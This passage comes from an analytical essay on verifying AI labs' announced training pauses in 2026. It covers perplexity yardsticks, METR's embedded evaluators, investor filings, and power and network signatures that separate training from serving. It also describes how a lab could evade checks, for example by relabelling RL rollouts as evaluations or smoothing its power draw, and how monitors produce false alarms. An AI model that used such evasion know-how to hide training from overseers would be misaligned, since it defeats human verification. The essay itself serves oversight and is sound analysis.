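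METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic's pace in October 2026 was about double its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to show the effect of a six-week standstill. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR has doubts about the estimate because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and because growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also prove too low if Anthropic automates more of its research.

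### Perplexity as a measure of pace

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different yardstick, one that looks at the pretrained model before any RL. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that labs should compare how well their models predict text they have not trained on. The measure is perplexity, and labs usually report its logarithm:

- log-perplexity = the average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)
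- perplexity = e^(log-perplexity), if the logarithm is natural

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 50% and the second 25%. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04, and the perplexity is 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

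OpenAI measures this on part of its internal code that it keeps out of training. Pachocki gives the log-perplexities in the table, and the other two columns follow from them if he used natural logarithms. The last column is a geometric average, which corresponds to an average of logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
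| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open maths problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | About 50% |

He wants the labs to agree on a level that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor their models better. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it also reflects better training methods. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, noting that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

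Publishing perplexity would help outsiders check a pause in pretraining, but not one in RL. If Anthropic published the figure for each new base model, a long delay in pretraining would appear as a longer wait before the next improvement. But Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models obviously improved over those years, but someone watching only perplexity would have seen almost no progress. The chart would also not have shown OpenAI's summer pause, which stopped RL.

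Comparing labs is harder than comparing one lab's models, because labs split text into tokens in different ways. Suppose a passage takes 1,000 tokens in one lab's system and 900 in another's, and the two labs' models predict the whole passage equally well. A log-perplexity of 0.80 at the first lab becomes 0.89 at the second, a bigger gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the total log loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. It is unclear whether OpenAI's chart corrects for the company's change of token system between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

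Choosing the text is a second difficulty. OpenAI can't have a rival's model tested on its private code unless it hands over the code or the rival hands over the model. An assessor both companies trust could run the test, or the labs could agree on a new text that none of them has seen. They would have to replace that text regularly, because a model can score well by remembering a text that has leaked into its training data.

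Some of any text is unpredictable, so a model's log-perplexity can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in log-perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum. A common limit would therefore be harder to interpret than to enforce, because a lab 0.02 above it might be a few weeks or a year from passing it.

According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), neither OpenAI's post nor the press coverage describes another developer agreeing to the proposal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that no comparable figures from other labs are available. Still, publishing the series gave OpenAI's competitors a clearer view of its position, which makes the figures more credible than a statement that carried no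 such disadvantage. The figures also show a steep acceleration in 2026, which is awkward to publish while calling for restraint.

### Staff, electricity and investors

A lab gives something up when it moves staff, so a transfer is better evidence than a promise. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post about the delay, RogerDearnaley cited Anthropic's transfers of researchers to alignment and safety as a reason to believe the company meant to do more than postpone a date. The number of people moved is hard to interpret without the size of the teams they left. A hundred transfers would be a tenth of a technical staff of 1,000 but a thirtieth of one of 3,000. A new job title doesn't settle what someone works on, because an engineer who moves to the alignment team may still build RL environments. Outsiders can follow some moves through professional profiles, job advertisements and the author lists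 of papers, but that takes months.

Electricity use is difficult to hide, so power data can disprove a claim that a data centre is idle. On its own, though, it can't show that a busy data centre has stopped training. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts, and a utility would notice if the lab switched it off. But a lab that pauses training gives the chips other work, as OpenAI's researchers did in August, and the power draw may barely change. At the same power per chip, OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 would need about 2,400 megawatts, so shutting down the whole cluster would cut the company's total by only 6%. The buildings where labs rent their chips may also house other customers, so a building's power use may not be the lab's alone.

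Statements to investors carry more weight because securities law punishes false ones. Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay in its 26 October prospectus, five weeks before Amodei announced it in his essay. The table compares the prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches and reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, with the essay.

| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
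|---|---|---|
| Work delayed | Pretraining of a new frontier base model | Pretraining of "our next model" |
| Timing | The company had "recently" chosen to delay | From November to January |
| Length | "for more than a month" | "at least six weeks" |
| Purpose | Better protection against theft of model weights and intellectual property | Mainly better security for the weights and better alignment |
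| Cost | Could slow capability gains relative to competitors and delay revenue | "very substantial" in a close race |

The two accounts are consistent on what Anthropic delayed and for how long, but only the essay gives alignment as a purpose. Anthropic may have added that aim in November, or its lawyers may have listed only the part they considered a risk to investors. The purpose affects how to judge when the run should resume, because it is easier for a company to test whether its weights have become harder to steal than whether its next model will be well aligned.

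The filing also shows that Anthropic had made the decision by 26 October, before the month in which it says the run was due to start. That supports Amodei's description of a planned postponement and doesn't fit NDTV's headline, since the company had no run to halt in October. NDTV's opening sentence also suggests a connection between the delay and security incidents during testing, but Amodei denies that any incident caused the delay.

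A company writes the risk section of an investor document partly to protect itself from lawsuits, so it has a reason to list every danger and explain fully how caution could hurt its business. Anthropic's risk section ran to about 94 pages. In a public essay, the same company has a reason to present the delay as responsible. A fact that appears in both documents is more credible than a fact found in only one of them, so the existence of the delay is better established than its purpose or exact dates.

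### What employees and assessors can see

Employees know things that charts can't show, such as whether a training run was scheduled, but their estimates are less useful. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff who used its most capable model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. It had objected to similar evidence when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's case did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the staff survey had problems with sample size, framing and the detail of the questions.

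A reporter or investigator should ask employees about specific events, such as the date a training run was due to start, because a second person or a calendar entry can confirm the answer. Employees asked how much the pause has slowed them down would probably have to guess. Those who own shares also have a financial stake in how the public sees the company.

Outside assessors with internal access can see what an employee sees and have some independence from the lab. Their access has grown quickly. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For its report of November 2026, it had access for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, to data on training, computing and the scores of unreleased models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown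 calls, research group says*, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", which an outsider relying on published documents would have missed.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement for embedded evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic may share architectural details when the stakes justify it. Clubic's article adds that Anthropic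 encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic says evaluators need access that extends to training and safeguards.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other assessors have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where assessors carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Assessors in the middle tier receive more information and can publish subject to redactions. A lab that says it has "outside evaluators" could mean any of these arrangements.

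The right to redact already limited METR's November report. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than they ideally would. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that explaining the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worry METR. That is a reasonable argument for hiding training methods, but it would be a poor one for hiding a run's start date, because competitors could learn almost nothing from it.

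It is harder to establish whether the evaluators are independent. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of models from the companies it assesses. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The number of evaluators is also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He also thinks Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners weakens its case, because large banks get whole teams with rotating staff.

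Krell's objection applies to an audit of everything Anthropic does. Checking a pause is a much smaller task, which a couple of people with access to the training schedule and job logs could do in days. Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk, because each extra organisation that holds a lab's secrets is another target for thieves. This matters when the delay is meant to prevent theft. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

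An outside investigation of an incident at a lab can explain why the lab had grounds to pause, but even a thorough report published soon after a pause may not check the pause itself. To do that, the investigators would also need records of which jobs ran afterwards and on which models. METR investigated the year's AI hacking incidents separately from its work on Anthropic's pace. It had published an outline in July of what a thorough investigation of such behaviour should establish and what access that might require.

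### Telling training from inference

An assessor with access still needs a way to tell what the machines are doing without reading every line of code. Power draw, network traffic and the chips' own records all give some evidence of this.

During pretraining, thousands of chips work in step. They calculate, exchange results and calculate again, so their power draw tends to rise and fall together, day and night for weeks. When a lab serves a model to users, separate groups of chips answer separate requests, and the load follows the users' day. A lab can make the two harder to tell apart by running evaluations in quiet hours or by smoothing the power draw, which it may want to do anyway to protect the electricity supply.

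Network traffic distinguishes training from serving more clearly. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, and several copies of it train in parallel on different data. After each step, every copy has to share its proposed change to each parameter. At two bytes per parameter, that is 2 terabytes per copy, or 100 gigabytes a second if a step takes 20 seconds. Copies that serve users only receive questions and send answers, so they don't need to exchange data with one another. The service in the earlier example, with about 35,000 replies a second of 1,000 tokens each, moves about 0.14 gigabytes of text a second at four bytes per token. One training copy therefore exchanges about 700 times as much data as the whole service sends and receives. A lab can compress the exchange or make it less often, but it would have to reduce the traffic by a very large factor to make it look like serving.

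RL is the hard case because its rollouts look like serving and only its updates look like training. A lab may also run the two in different places, as Cursor did, and an inspector at a site that only generates rollouts would see only inference.

The steady arrival of new weights would reveal the rollouts. A model that generates rollouts gets new weights after every training step, while one that serves customers keeps the same weights until the lab releases an update. But the updates can be small, so an inspector would have to know where to look for them. Cursor needed only a few gigabytes for each one. At 3 gigabytes every 20 minutes, the average is 2.5 megabytes a second, less than 2% of the text traffic in the serving example.

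Even an observer who sees all the traffic can't always tell whether a lab is doing the training it said it would pause. An evaluation can use the same tasks, tools and graders as an RL run and differ only in that the lab doesn't use the scores to change the weights. A lab could also call a batch of rollouts an evaluation, store the rollouts and fine-tune on them later. An RL update to a frontier model looks much like a repair to a released model or the distillation of a smaller one, and a partial pause usually exempts at least one of those last two.

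False alarms also make a partial pause harder to check, because most work during the pause is legitimate. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 jobs a day, of which 10 break the terms of the pause, and an automated monitor classifies 95% of jobs correctly. The monitor would catch 9 or 10 of the violations but also flag about 50 legitimate jobs. People would then have to examine about 60 flagged jobs a day, of which only about one in six would be a real violation.

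If every chip-hour is assigned to a named job, an assessor can also check whether the jobs add up to the lab's total capacity. A cluster of 100,000 chips supplies 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. Records that account for 99% of them would leave 336,000 unexplained, enough for 17 of the 60-step stretches of RL in the earlier example. A large pretraining run would not fit in that gap. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's largest estimate, takes about 350 million chip-hours, or ten times what the cluster supplies in two weeks. Anthropic's delay should therefore be much easier to verify than OpenAI's RL pause was.

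For a run that has already started, a lab can also commit in advance to the checkpoint it will resume from. On the first day of the pause, it gives an assessor a cryptographic hash of the latest checkpoint. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so the assessor can use it to confirm that training resumes from the same file. This takes almost no effort and doesn't reveal anything about the model. The assessor would still need the record of chip use, because the hash can't rule out that the lab trained another copy during the pause.

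### The critics' case

Tech Trenches complains that outsiders can't check Anthropic's dates, which is true of the public but may not be true of METR. METR had data from the company covering training and computing until 29 October, and its embedded staff had been in place for more than six weeks when Amodei published his essay. METR could have seen the schedule, though it isn't public whether it checked it. A brief statement from METR about the original date would answer much of this criticism.

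Another suspicion is that Anthropic had already planned a gap between pretraining runs and merely called it a slowdown. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved its computing power to post-training anyway. METR found that three models had finished training between July and October, and a lab that has just completed three models might well want time before it starts on a larger one. But the completion dates don't show when the next pretraining run was due. Anthropic also described the delay to investors as a choice that could reduce its revenue and weaken its position against competitors, which would be an odd way to describe an ordinary gap.

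Defenders reply that a false announcement would be too dangerous for the company. Jacob Young, answering Archimedes, expected someone to blow the whistle if Anthropic used the statement as cover for racing ahead. Another commenter, Afterimage, thought a mostly fake pause would sacrifice the company's reputation for a very small gain. A false prospectus would also carry legal risk. These are good reasons to think Anthropic won't secretly start the run in December, because many employees would know and the statement would be plainly untrue. They are much weaker reasons to rule out a description that is true but flattering. If the chips were already scheduled for RL until Christmas, everything Anthropic has published could still be true, and an employee would have nothing illegal to report.

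The blog Tech Trenches has also criticised the timing, claiming that every warning from Anthropic in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event, although its author concedes that he can't prove anyone planned it. The pattern is weak evidence of planning because such events are so frequent. Anthropic released models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November, so every day from 22 September to the end of November was within 17 days of one of these events.

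The critics have a stronger case when they ask for rules in place of trust. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wants pacing that is predictable and that others can verify. A lab could meet both conditions for the next delay with little effort. It could give an embedded evaluator the planned start date of each frontier run as soon as it sets the date, and the evaluator could later publish how many days the date moved and why. This would also show how often runs slip for ordinary reasons, a baseline that readers of Amodei's essay lack.

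### Eight questions for any announcement

An outsider who wants to judge a partial pause can ask the same eight questions about each announcement. The table applies them to Anthropic's pretraining delay, using information that was public at the start of December 2026.

| Question | What is public | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: which work stops? | The start of pretraining for the next frontier model | How large a run counts as the next frontier model |
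| Exemptions: what may continue? | Smaller-scale research, safety work and service to customers | Any limit on the size of the research or on RL for existing models |
| Prior schedule: what would have happened otherwise? | The run was due to start in November | The exact day, and whether the chips and data would have been ready |
| Length: how long does it last? | At least six weeks, until January | The end date, since Anthropic can extend the delay |
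| Condition for resuming: what has to be true first? | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on security and alignment | The tests it will use and the results it needs |
| Freed resources: where do staff and chips go? | Dozens of staff have moved to safety and security teams, and more than 100 others are moving | What the chips reserved for the run are doing |
| Outside access: who can check? | Six METR employees with access close to that of staff | Whether they have checked the original date or will confirm the start |
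| Breach: what happens if the lab breaks its word? | Legal risk if it misled investors, and damage to its reputation | Any specific penalty; Anthropic has announced none |
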